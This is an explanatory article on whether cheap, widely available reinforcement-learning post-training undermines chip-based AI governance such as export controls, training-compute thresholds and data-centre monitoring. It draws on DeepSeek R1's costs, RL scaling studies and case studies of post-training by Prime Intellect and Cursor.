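# Compute governance when post-training and reinforcement learning are cheap and widely spread

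## What compute governance assumes

Compute governance tries to steer artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware it needs. Governments restrict who may buy the most powerful chips, attach legal duties to models that took an unusual amount of computing to train, or try to track the large sites where training happens. In this literature, "compute" means either the computing work that trains or runs a model or the chips that do that work. The approach took shape when the most reliable way to get a better model was to make the initial training run bigger. Since 2024, developers have gotten more of their improvement from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and a number of researchers now argue that this shift will make chip-based policies less effective.

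### Making and running a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) used to predict what follows a stretch of text. Training means setting those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages that take widely different amounts of compute.

In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images for a model meant for hospitals, and reinforcement learning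 (RL). In RL, the model produces attempts at a task, called rollouts, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do the scoring by checking the answer or running the code, so the developer can repeat the cycle many times with little human labour.

Inference is running a model to produce output. A company that deploys a model does inference every time a customer asks a question, and recent "reasoning" models do a lot of it per question because they write out long intermediate steps before answering. RL also needs inference, since a rollout is model output. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training and argues that growth in each has quite different policy consequences.

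Training runs are usually measured by their total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do vast numbers of these at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip, as 990 trillion operations per second and assumes that a training run achieves about 30% of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would take 20,000 H100s roughly six and a half months.

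### The case for governing through chips

Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argue at length for compute governance. AI has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. The group argues that compute matters enough to be worth controlling and is the only input a government can realistically control.

The growth of training runs is the evidence that compute matters. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Over the same period, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or so, and developers made up the difference by buying far more chips. They had good reason to, because researchers had found "scaling laws", which show that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. Developers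 could therefore estimate in advance what a bigger run would bring. This regularity could help regulators too. Caputo (2025) observes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a government that tracked chips and energy could see which companies were scaling up and roughly forecast what kind of model to expect from them.

Sastry and colleagues argue that control is feasible because AI hardware has four properties. First, it is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and the data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. Power demand has since grown, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put it well above 100 megawatts for the largest training runs. Second, chips are excludable, meaning that an owner can keep others from using them. Anyone who wants a chip's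 output must possess the chip or rent time on it, and a chip working on one job cannot work on another at the same time. Third, chips are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed and memory. Fourth, their supply depends on a few firms. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design.

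Data, algorithms and trained models have none of this. They are files that cost almost nothing to copy. Sastry and colleagues note that in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and train further, are more like encryption than like the centrifuges that enrich uranium. It concludes that governance should shift towards hardware, which can be physically inspected.

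Most regulation deals with harmful uses of a finished product. Compute governance intervenes earlier, partly because models are easy to copy. A single copy runs on modest hardware, an attacker can steal it, and no authority could find every place where someone runs it. The training run that produced it is much harder to hide. Rules aimed at data-centre AI chips would also leave ordinary computing alone, because Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

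Their paper acknowledges limits to what compute governance can reach. It notes that fine-tuning and RL from human feedback typically take much less compute than pre-training, and that changes made after training with little compute can alter a model's behaviour in ways that matter for safety. This was a side issue in early 2024.

### Three levers and what each one needs

Export controls deny chips to particular countries or buyers. Since October 2022, the United States has barred sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI, along with much of the equipment for making them, but has left gaming chips largely unrestricted. Such controls work only if the capability they aim to restrict depends on chips that the target cannot obtain, replace or do without. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that, in practice, this requires verifying who uses a chip after its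 sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and preventing the target from renting equivalent chips in the cloud or pooling many weaker ones. He adds that the export rules themselves provide none of these abilities.

Training-compute thresholds attach legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 used 10²⁶. A threshold is meant to let a regulator pick out the few models that might be dangerous without examining all the others. This works only if someone can measure the training compute or report it truthfully, and if the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones and continues to do so as methods change. Ansari finds that existing regimes rely on the developer's own figures. In a companion paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), he describes current practice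 as "a governance of training", because none of the thresholds he surveys attaches duties to inference.

A government can monitor large computing sites to learn who is training what. It can keep a register of big clusters, require cloud companies to report on their largest customers, or require know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier must find out who its customer is and who owns or controls it. The revoked US order required reports on any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. Monitoring works if the training that matters happens at a small number of large sites, and if the operators of those sites can identify their customers and distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Most AI developers rent their chips, so cloud companies would do much of the monitoring.

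The levers differ in purpose and in who has to comply, but they rest on the same view of how AI advances. According to Caputo, nearly every major regulation in force or in draft in early 2025 relied on the belief that bigger pre-training runs are the main source of new capability. Sastry and colleagues had argued more generally that compute governance is more effective when a capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They expected better algorithms, cheaper chips and training methods that need less communication between machines to slowly weaken all three conditions.

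### The argument from cheap reinforcement learning

Later writers argue that RL makes this slow erosion more abrupt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. The following argument against chip-based controls combines points from several authors.

1. RL adds much capability for little compute.
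2. Many organisations have a capable base model and the means to train it further.
3. The work of RL can run on weaker chips and on scattered hardware.
4. The levers act only on large concentrations of compute.

Therefore the levers lose their grip.

Stages of training differ in how much they improve a model per unit of compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives reasoning training, which typically combines fine-tuning with RL, as the most pertinent example. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that RL also lowered the relative importance of pre-training indirectly, by making models better at turning extra inference into better answers. Under Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training (0.7 orders of magnitude). A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given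 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷, provided the gains do not level off first. Its training compute would still be below both the EU threshold and the one in the old US executive order.

"Little compute" needs to be stated as an absolute amount, though. RL that takes a tenth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP pre-training run is a small addition for the developer that did that run, but it would occupy 20,000 H100s for almost three weeks, which is a lot of compute for anyone else.

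The premise that many organisations can start from a capable base model depends largely on open weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that China cannot easily acquire the newest training chips but can download and build on models that US companies trained on them. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a more capable one, widens access further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. The premise includes means as well as models because an organisation also needs staff, software and tasks that a program can score.

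The claim about hardware depends on how the work is divided among machines. In conventional pre-training, thousands of chips process different slices of the data and must constantly combine their results over very fast links. Rollouts are independent, so machines in different places can generate them without exchanging data with one another. These machines return the text and scores, and occasionally receive updated weights. Kryś and colleagues judge post-training "particularly well-suited" to such conditions. They distinguish distributed training, in which one developer spreads a run over several sites, from decentralised training, in which many independent parties contribute hardware and nobody is in overall charge. Newer algorithms make both easier, often reducing the need for synchronisation by a factor of up to 500.

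Compute governance is intentionally narrow. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exclude small-scale computing altogether, to protect privacy and economic freedom. A policy that follows their advice does not cover a training run on a few hundred rented chips.

The conclusion depends on all of the premises. If RL needed little compute but only a few firms had a base model worth training, a government could deal with those firms directly. Export controls and site monitoring would still be effective if base models were widely available but RL required a large cluster of the best chips.

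Even if every premise is granted, "lose their grip" can mean two things. The levers could fail to slow the frontier, meaning the most capable models and the companies that build them, or they could fail to stop a given capability from spreading, so that many others can soon do what the leaders could do last year. These can happen separately because, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) explains, a gain in efficiency lets followers re-create an existing capability with less compute and also lets the companies with the most chips go further with what they have. Sastry and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls over time while the compute needed for the frontier rises.

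Which meaning matters depends on the aim. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival cares about the gap between them, which cheap RL won't necessarily shrink if the leader can use it too. If the aim is to prevent the spread of models that can help design pathogens, what matters is whether others reach that level of capability, however far ahead the leader is. Kryś and colleagues expect powerful models to become more of a commodity, but they still expect export controls to matter because the developers with the most chips will keep an advantage.

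## What reinforcement learning costs and what it adds

The argument against chip-based controls starts from the premise that RL adds much capability for little compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published enough about its R1 reasoning model to check how much compute one important run used. RL's effect on capability is harder to establish. RL clearly raises test scores, but researchers disagree about whether a model gains new abilities or only gets better at using those it already had, and the answer affects what a government would need to control.

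### One training step

The RL behind reasoning models relies on problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's full technical account, describes a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

At each step the training system draws a batch of problems, and the model writes several rollouts for each. A program scores every rollout, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then compares rollouts for the same problem. If rollout i has the score rᵢ, its "advantage" is

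Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean score of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If 4 of 16 rollouts solve a problem, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It also caps the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

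If all 16 rollouts fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that dropping such problems from the batch improved the final result. RL of this kind needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time, which matters for the dispute over whether RL gives models new abilities.

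Inference takes most of the chip time. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time because each token depends on those before it, and the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for every token. Its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. During the update, the whole rollout already exists, so the chip can process the tokens together and runs much closer to full speed. Rollouts also vary in length, and in a simple set-up the chips that finish early are idle until the slowest is done. Khatri and colleagues ran generation and training on separate groups of chips and continuously streamed finished rollouts from one to the other. This reached about the same final performance as the usual batch method with much less compute, because fewer chips were idle.

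### Estimating the compute

For a model with N active parameters (those that take part in processing each token), generating one token takes about 2N FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP, with about 2N to run the model forward and 4N to work out how to change the weights. Generating a token and then training on it therefore takes about 8N FLOP.

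A reinforcement learning run on a model with 32 billion active parameters might take 1,000 steps, each with 512 problems, 16 rollouts per problem and 8,000 tokens per rollout. The run would generate about 66 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, it would use about 1.7×10²² FLOP, roughly one six-hundredth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. This would take some 19,000 hours on one H100 working at 25% of its peak speed, or about a day and a half on 512 of them. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumes for its own chips, the run would cost around $38,000.

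Generation uses a quarter of these FLOP but takes more than a quarter of the time. If the chips reached 10% of peak speed while generating and 50% while training, they would average 25%, and generation would take over 60% of the time.

The estimate leaves out several uses of compute. Attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier text, takes more compute as rollouts grow longer, and the 2N rule doesn't include that increase. Many set-ups also run a second copy of the model to measure drift. Some tasks need a separate model for scoring or thousands of small virtual computers for testing code. The estimate also excludes the compute needed to repeat failed runs.

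### What DeepSeek paid

DeepSeek trained two models, R1-Zero and R1, from its base model, DeepSeek-V3. It trained R1-Zero with RL alone. For R1, it first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of example conversations, then applied RL, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples and applied RL a second time. DeepSeek trained both models on 512 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with similar peak speed but slower links between chips. R1-Zero took about 198 hours and R1 about 80.

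| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the V3 model | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The V3 figures come from Willison's *deepseek v3*, and the others from *DeepSeek-R1*. The three later stages total 147,000 chip-hours and $294,000, about 5% of the cost of the V3 run.

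DeepSeek's run also shows that the 8N rule can badly underestimate chip time. R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, and V3 has 37 billion active parameters. If the average rollout had been 8,000 tokens long, the rule would give 1.3×10²² FLOP, or about 14,000 chip-hours at 25% of peak speed. The run took 101,000 chip-hours, about seven times as many. Even if every rollout had reached the maximum length DeepSeek allowed, the rule would account for only about 70,000 of those hours. The chips must have spent much of the run waiting or doing work the rule leaves out.

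Estimates of RL's share of total compute vary widely for the same reason. Khatri and colleagues count chip-hours and put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of pre-training compute, while Epoch AI puts it at one-fifth in a footnote. The higher estimate is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's figures. In FLOP, the 8N rule gives about 0.4% for 8,000-token rollouts and less than 2% for rollouts of the maximum length.

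During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). With a majority vote over several answers, it reached 86.7%. The comparison between the finished R1 and the ordinary chat version of V3 covers a wider range of tasks.

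| Test | Subject | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval | Following format instructions | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The largest gains were in mathematics and short programming problems, where a program can check the answer. Gains in software repair and factual recall were much smaller. DeepSeek attributed its weak results in software engineering to a lack of RL training data for such work and expected the next version to do better. The table doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because R1 also had two rounds of fine-tuning. It may also understate the gain, since DeepSeek trained the chat version of V3 partly on reasoning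 from R1-type models.

RL on its own also left the model awkward to use. R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and scored only 46.6% on IF-Eval, an instruction-following benchmark. Guo and colleagues attribute the final model's improvement at following instructions to the later training stages.

### What the price of the final run leaves out

The $294,000 covers only the computing for the last successful runs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds about $6 million for the base model, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives outside estimates of tens of millions to several hundred million dollars for the base model. These estimates differ largely because some include research, hardware and salaries, while others count only the rental value of the chips during the run. An organisation that downloads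 an open-weight base model pays none of the cost of training it.

Failed experiments cost money too. DeepSeek's cost table leaves out the trials it ran on a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, before moving to the full-sized one. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours in their research on RL methods, four times as much as their largest single run. They published the recipe, so later developers can avoid much of this expense by not repeating the failures.

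Tasks and scoring are a separate expense. DeepSeek gathered 66,000 pairs of answers to train a model that scores helpfulness and 106,000 labelled prompts for one that scores safety, and people checked some of its reasoning examples. For work that is less clearly defined than competition mathematics, developers have to build practice environments with tools, assignments and marking schemes. Epoch AI notes that the developers of Kimi K2, another Chinese model, had other models generate such environments, which replaces some human labour with compute that a FLOP count may miss.

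The published total also leaves out staff costs, and a group that rents 512 chips for twelve days would still lack DeepSeek's engineers. The Nature paper lists more than 150 authors, but many of them presumably worked on the base model or on systems that DeepSeek uses for everything, so it would be wrong to count all their salaries as a cost of R1.

### How cheap it can get

A small experiment can cost only hundreds of dollars. The 8N estimate is proportional to the model's size, the number of rollouts and their length. Using a model with 1.5 billion parameters in the worked example cuts the run from 19,000 to about 900 H100-hours. Also reducing each step to 128 problems with 8 rollouts each cuts it to about 110 H100-hours, or $220 at $2 an hour.

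Low-rank adapters reduce the hardware requirement further. The developer freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional numbers that modify their effect. This saves much more memory than compute. Full training of a 32-billion-parameter model typically requires keeping about 500 gigabytes of weights and related values in memory, which would fill seven H100s before any working space, while the frozen weights alone take about 64 gigabytes. Adapters remove roughly 2N of the 6N training compute per token and leave generation unchanged, so the total falls from 8N to about 6N. They therefore help a developer with few chips more than one trying to reduce chip-hours.

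Small runs produce real gains. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying GRPO to a 4-billion-parameter base model nearly doubled its score on 120 AIME problems, from 10.0% to 19.3%. On an easier set of 500 mathematics problems, the score rose from 71.1% to 84.4%.

These gains don't carry over well to other subjects. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released RL models with the models they started from. Eighteen had at most 7 billion parameters, and all 20 had trained on competition mathematics. On physics problems, at the answer length each had trained with, they gained an average of less than 5 percentage points. One, Open-RS3, showed no measurable change. Yang is an individual researcher and the paper is a preprint, but the study covers far more models than most. It suggests that a low-cost run mainly improves a model's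 score in the subject it trained on.

Even some of that gain may be possible without training. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their RL-trained model began nearly every answer with "Alright". When they forced the base model to begin with the same word, it recovered 35% of the gain from RL on the AIME problems.

### How expensive it has become

Leading developers have moved in the other direction. According to Epoch AI, pre-training took 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Epoch guesses that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, used less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, its probable base. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%, and Epoch argues that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

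A return like that gives developers a reason to put more compute into RL. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. That pace can't last, because a developer that starts with RL at a tenth of pre-training compute would be using as much for RL as for pre-training within five months, and after that RL can grow only as fast as the developer's total supply of chips. The estimate describes a period of catching up, and it implies that RL could soon make up most of the training compute for leading models.

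For a developer whose pre-training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, RL on the same scale would need about 6,000 times as much compute as the worked example. The first round of RL on a strong base model takes little compute, but further RL takes much more once a company has made the easy gains.

How much these larger budgets buy is the subject of the study by Khatri and colleagues, who mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Their largest run took 100,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. That is about as many hours as R1-Zero needed, on faster chips and for a much smaller model. They found that progress follows an S-shaped curve. If C is the compute spent so far and C_mid the amount at which the model has made half of its possible gain, then

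share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

where B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, B was about 2 for their best recipe. At that value, a run that has used a third of C_mid has made 10% of its possible gain, and a run that has used three times C_mid has made 90%. Going from there to ten times C_mid adds only another nine points. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of the largest run and correctly predicted the rest.

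The curve holds for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Its ceiling rose when the model could write longer answers, when batches were larger, and when the last layer of the network used more precise arithmetic. A larger model raised it more. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the RL compute. A developer with few chips can therefore get most of what RL offers on a given base model and a given set of problems. The leaders' advantage is that they can move to a bigger base model and harder problems once the curve flattens. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics, with one combined run on mathematics and code. Khatri and colleagues measured progress on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems.

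Reinforcement learning (RL) can increase the compute needed to use a model, because it teaches the model to write longer answers. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumes was its base. It separates the improvement at equal answer length from the improvement due to longer answers. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points, of which 6 remained at equal length and 28 came from answers up to 30 times as long. Longer answers accounted for 82% of the gain on that test, 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a set of mock AIME problems.

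This estimate comes from one pair of models, and Epoch researchers who used the same data put the split closer to half and half. On either estimate, much of the benefit comes with a cost each time someone uses the model. Scores rose by roughly equal amounts each time answer length was multiplied by the same factor, so each further gain of the same size costs more than the last. An organisation that can afford to train a reasoning model may not be able to afford to run it at full strength for many users.

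### Does RL create ability or draw it out?

Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem 2% of the time. In 256 attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once. If RL raises the success rate to 80%, the model does much better on a single attempt, even though the base model could already solve the problem sometimes.

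*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to models from several families, with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Six RL algorithms gave much the same result. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes correct answers more likely but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Distillation from a stronger model did extend that range.

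The base models might have been guessing, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 problems only rarely, but it produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them. Lucky guesses are much less of a problem in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

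ProRL, by Liu and colleagues (2025), is the best-known reply. According to Khatri and colleagues, the ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for 16,000 chip-hours, far longer than usual, and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. On this view, the models Yue and colleagues tested had not been trained for long enough. Wen and colleagues (2025) instead challenged the measure. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites their finding that RL extends reasoning ability when a solution counts only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

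Later work partly supports both sides. Yang looked for problems that the RL model could solve but on which its starting model gave eight complete, wrong answers. After subtracting the reverse cases, such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the RL models had solved, and only 3.5% held up on further sampling or a close reading. Most of the remaining gain came from reaching an answer before running out of space or from getting familiar types of problem right more often. The models included an updated version of ProRL, whose whole gain on physics at its training length came from finishing before it ran out of space. However, Yang's test is strict, because a problem can't count as newly solvable if the starting model runs out of space even once in eight tries. All 20 starting models were also already reasoning models, which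 left RL less to add.

Zhang and colleagues found that a small number of token choices can account for most of the difference between a base model and its RL version. They let the base model write each answer but substituted the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of RL's gain on AIME. A few well-placed substitutions can have a large effect because each one changes everything the base model writes afterwards. Given 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%, which fits the claim that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

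The strongest counter-example comes from a narrower field, the writing of formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. *AuXSpec* (2026) used RL to train a 27-billion-parameter model for this task. The starting model solved 85.7% of the test problems within 256 attempts, while the RL model solved 88.2% within 8 attempts and eventually reached 96.3%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model never did, and missed only one that the starting model solved. If the starting model had merely needed more attempts, it should have closed that gap.

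A model can't learn through RL from a problem on which every rollout fails, so RL can't directly teach it something wholly out of reach. It may do so indirectly, if practice on easier problems leads the model to succeed occasionally on harder ones, which then begin to produce a signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for this kind of graduated training. For short runs on mathematics, the evidence suggests that RL mainly draws out abilities the model already has. Longer training on a well-chosen sequence of tasks may do more. Almost all the public evidence comes from models far smaller than those at the frontier, so we can infer little from it about what the largest RL budgets achieve.

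### What each answer means for control

If RL mostly draws out existing ability, a model's capabilities depend mainly on its base model. A company that publishes its base model also publishes most of the ability that others will later draw out on a small budget, and limits on RL compute would come too late. Safety testers who give a base model one attempt per question will underestimate it, so they would need to sample it hundreds of times or do some RL themselves. This would also help regulators somewhat, because a group with a weak base model could not reach the frontier through cheap RL.

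If RL creates ability, RL compute deserves the same attention as pre-training compute, and nobody can fully judge a base model at release. The cost would still be modest by industry standards. Scaling ProRL's 16,000 hours in proportion to parameter count, from 1.5 billion to V3's 37 billion, gives about 400,000 chip-hours, or $800,000 at DeepSeek's rental price, which many companies could afford but a hobbyist could not.

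For some dangers, the distinction between RL adding new abilities and only making a model more reliable matters less than it seems. A user who can check answers automatically can run a base model 256 times and keep the answer that works, but someone who wants help with a laboratory procedure has no such check and depends on the first answer being right. Small differences in reliability also matter more in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it about 82% of the time. RL that only improves reliability can therefore take a model from usually failing at a long task to usually completing it.

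## Which organisations can now post-train a capable model

Cheap RL threatens chip-based controls only if many organisations can do it. "Spread" here means growth in the number of independent organisations that have a capable base model and the means to train it further. A developer that divides one run among several data centres doesn't add to that number. For example, Cursor, a US company that sells an AI code editor, used GPUs in three regions to train its Composer 2 model, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A government would still have had only one company to regulate.

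### Two organisations that did it

Prime Intellect, a company that builds open tools for training AI, published a full account of how it post-trained another firm's base model (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). It started with the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Prime Intellect fine-tuned it in two stages and then applied RL. Z.ai had also post-trained the same base, so the results show how an outsider compares with the original developer.

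| Test | Subject | GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect) | GLM-4.6 (Z.ai, larger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 84.6% | 90.8% | 92.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 82.0% | 88.0% | 90.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Short programming problems | 61.5% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 73.3% | 74.4% | 78.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 13.3% | 14.6% | 13.3% |
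| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning | 73.9% | 81.9% | 83.1% |

Prime Intellect ran most of these tests itself, with code that anyone can rerun. Its INTELLECT-3 scored higher than Z.ai's older model on all six, though by only about a point on two. Z.ai's newer GLM-4.6, which has more than three times as many parameters, still beat INTELLECT-3 on five of the six, so better post-training closed only part of the gap between a medium-sized model and a large one.

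Cursor started from a much larger model, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released with open weights. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued pre-training it on a large dataset of mostly code, then trained it with RL on coding tasks. On CursorBench, which Cursor compiled from its own engineers' working sessions, the model's score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. That put the resulting model, Composer 2, between two leading closed models of the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9%).

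Cursor designed the training tasks to resemble real use of its product, so its own benchmark is likely to show a larger gain than other tests. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it rose from 65.1% to 73.7% in Cursor's set-up, but Moonshot reports 73.0% for the unmodified model in its own set-up. Some of the SWE-bench gain may therefore come from the tools around the model.

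Composer 2 also provides evidence from a large model on whether RL creates ability. Its average score and its best score across several attempts both rose during RL. This conflicts with the finding in smaller models that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

### What the work requires

The base model is the easiest part to get because anyone can download one, but few developers make strong ones. Kimi, GLM, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS account for nearly all the open models that the companies and services in this section have used. Four of the six developers are Chinese. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, a US start-up, released an open-weight model, Inkling (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). An organisation that only post-trains depends on these developers to keep releasing models, though it can keep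 those it has already downloaded.

The supply of tasks that can be scored reliably varies widely by subject. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on 21,200 mathematics problems, 29,300 science problems, 11,600 logic puzzles and 8,600 programming problems, largely from public collections. The company also runs the Environments Hub, a public library of practice environments for RL. The hub gained more than 500 environments within a few months, covering law, finance and web browsing as well as mathematics. To check one environment, the company trained a 4-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web. The training used 884 worked examples and 122 steps of RL, and the model's success rate rose.

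Scoring can still produce errors, even on easy material. Senghaas and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejected a noticeable share of correct mathematics answers, so they had a second model review every answer the checker had marked wrong.

Realistic work is much harder to turn into training tasks. Cursor gives each rollout its own virtual computer with a complete programming environment, and each of its clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of these at once. It also runs a copy of its product's back end so that the model can practise with the tools customers use. INTELLECT-3's programming exercises needed about 4,000 simpler virtual computers. A competitor could download Kimi K2.5 in a day, but it would have to build its own version of Cursor's system and find realistic tasks to run on it.

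Software is no longer much of an obstacle. Prime Intellect has released its training program, prime-rl, which runs on anything from a single machine to thousands of GPUs.

People are harder to replace, though a fairly small team can do this work if it has the right skills. The INTELLECT-3 report has 22 authors, compared with more than 150 for DeepSeek's paper on R1 in *Nature*. Failures reported by Prime Intellect and Cursor show what those skills are. Prime Intellect found that the program generating rollouts and the program updating the weights can give the same token quite different probabilities, even with identical weights. Unless engineers correct for this, a run can crash after several days. Cursor found that a faster, approximate form of division in one of its number formats caused training to break down after about a hundred steps. No published report covers every such fault, so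 a team needs people who can recognise a new one.

### How many chips it takes

Prime Intellect used 512 Nvidia H200s, which are H100s with more memory, for two months. If the chips ran the whole time, that is about 740,000 chip-hours, or $1.5 million at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for its older chips. This is five times the chip time DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1 together, partly because Prime Intellect's figure includes test runs, which DeepSeek left out.

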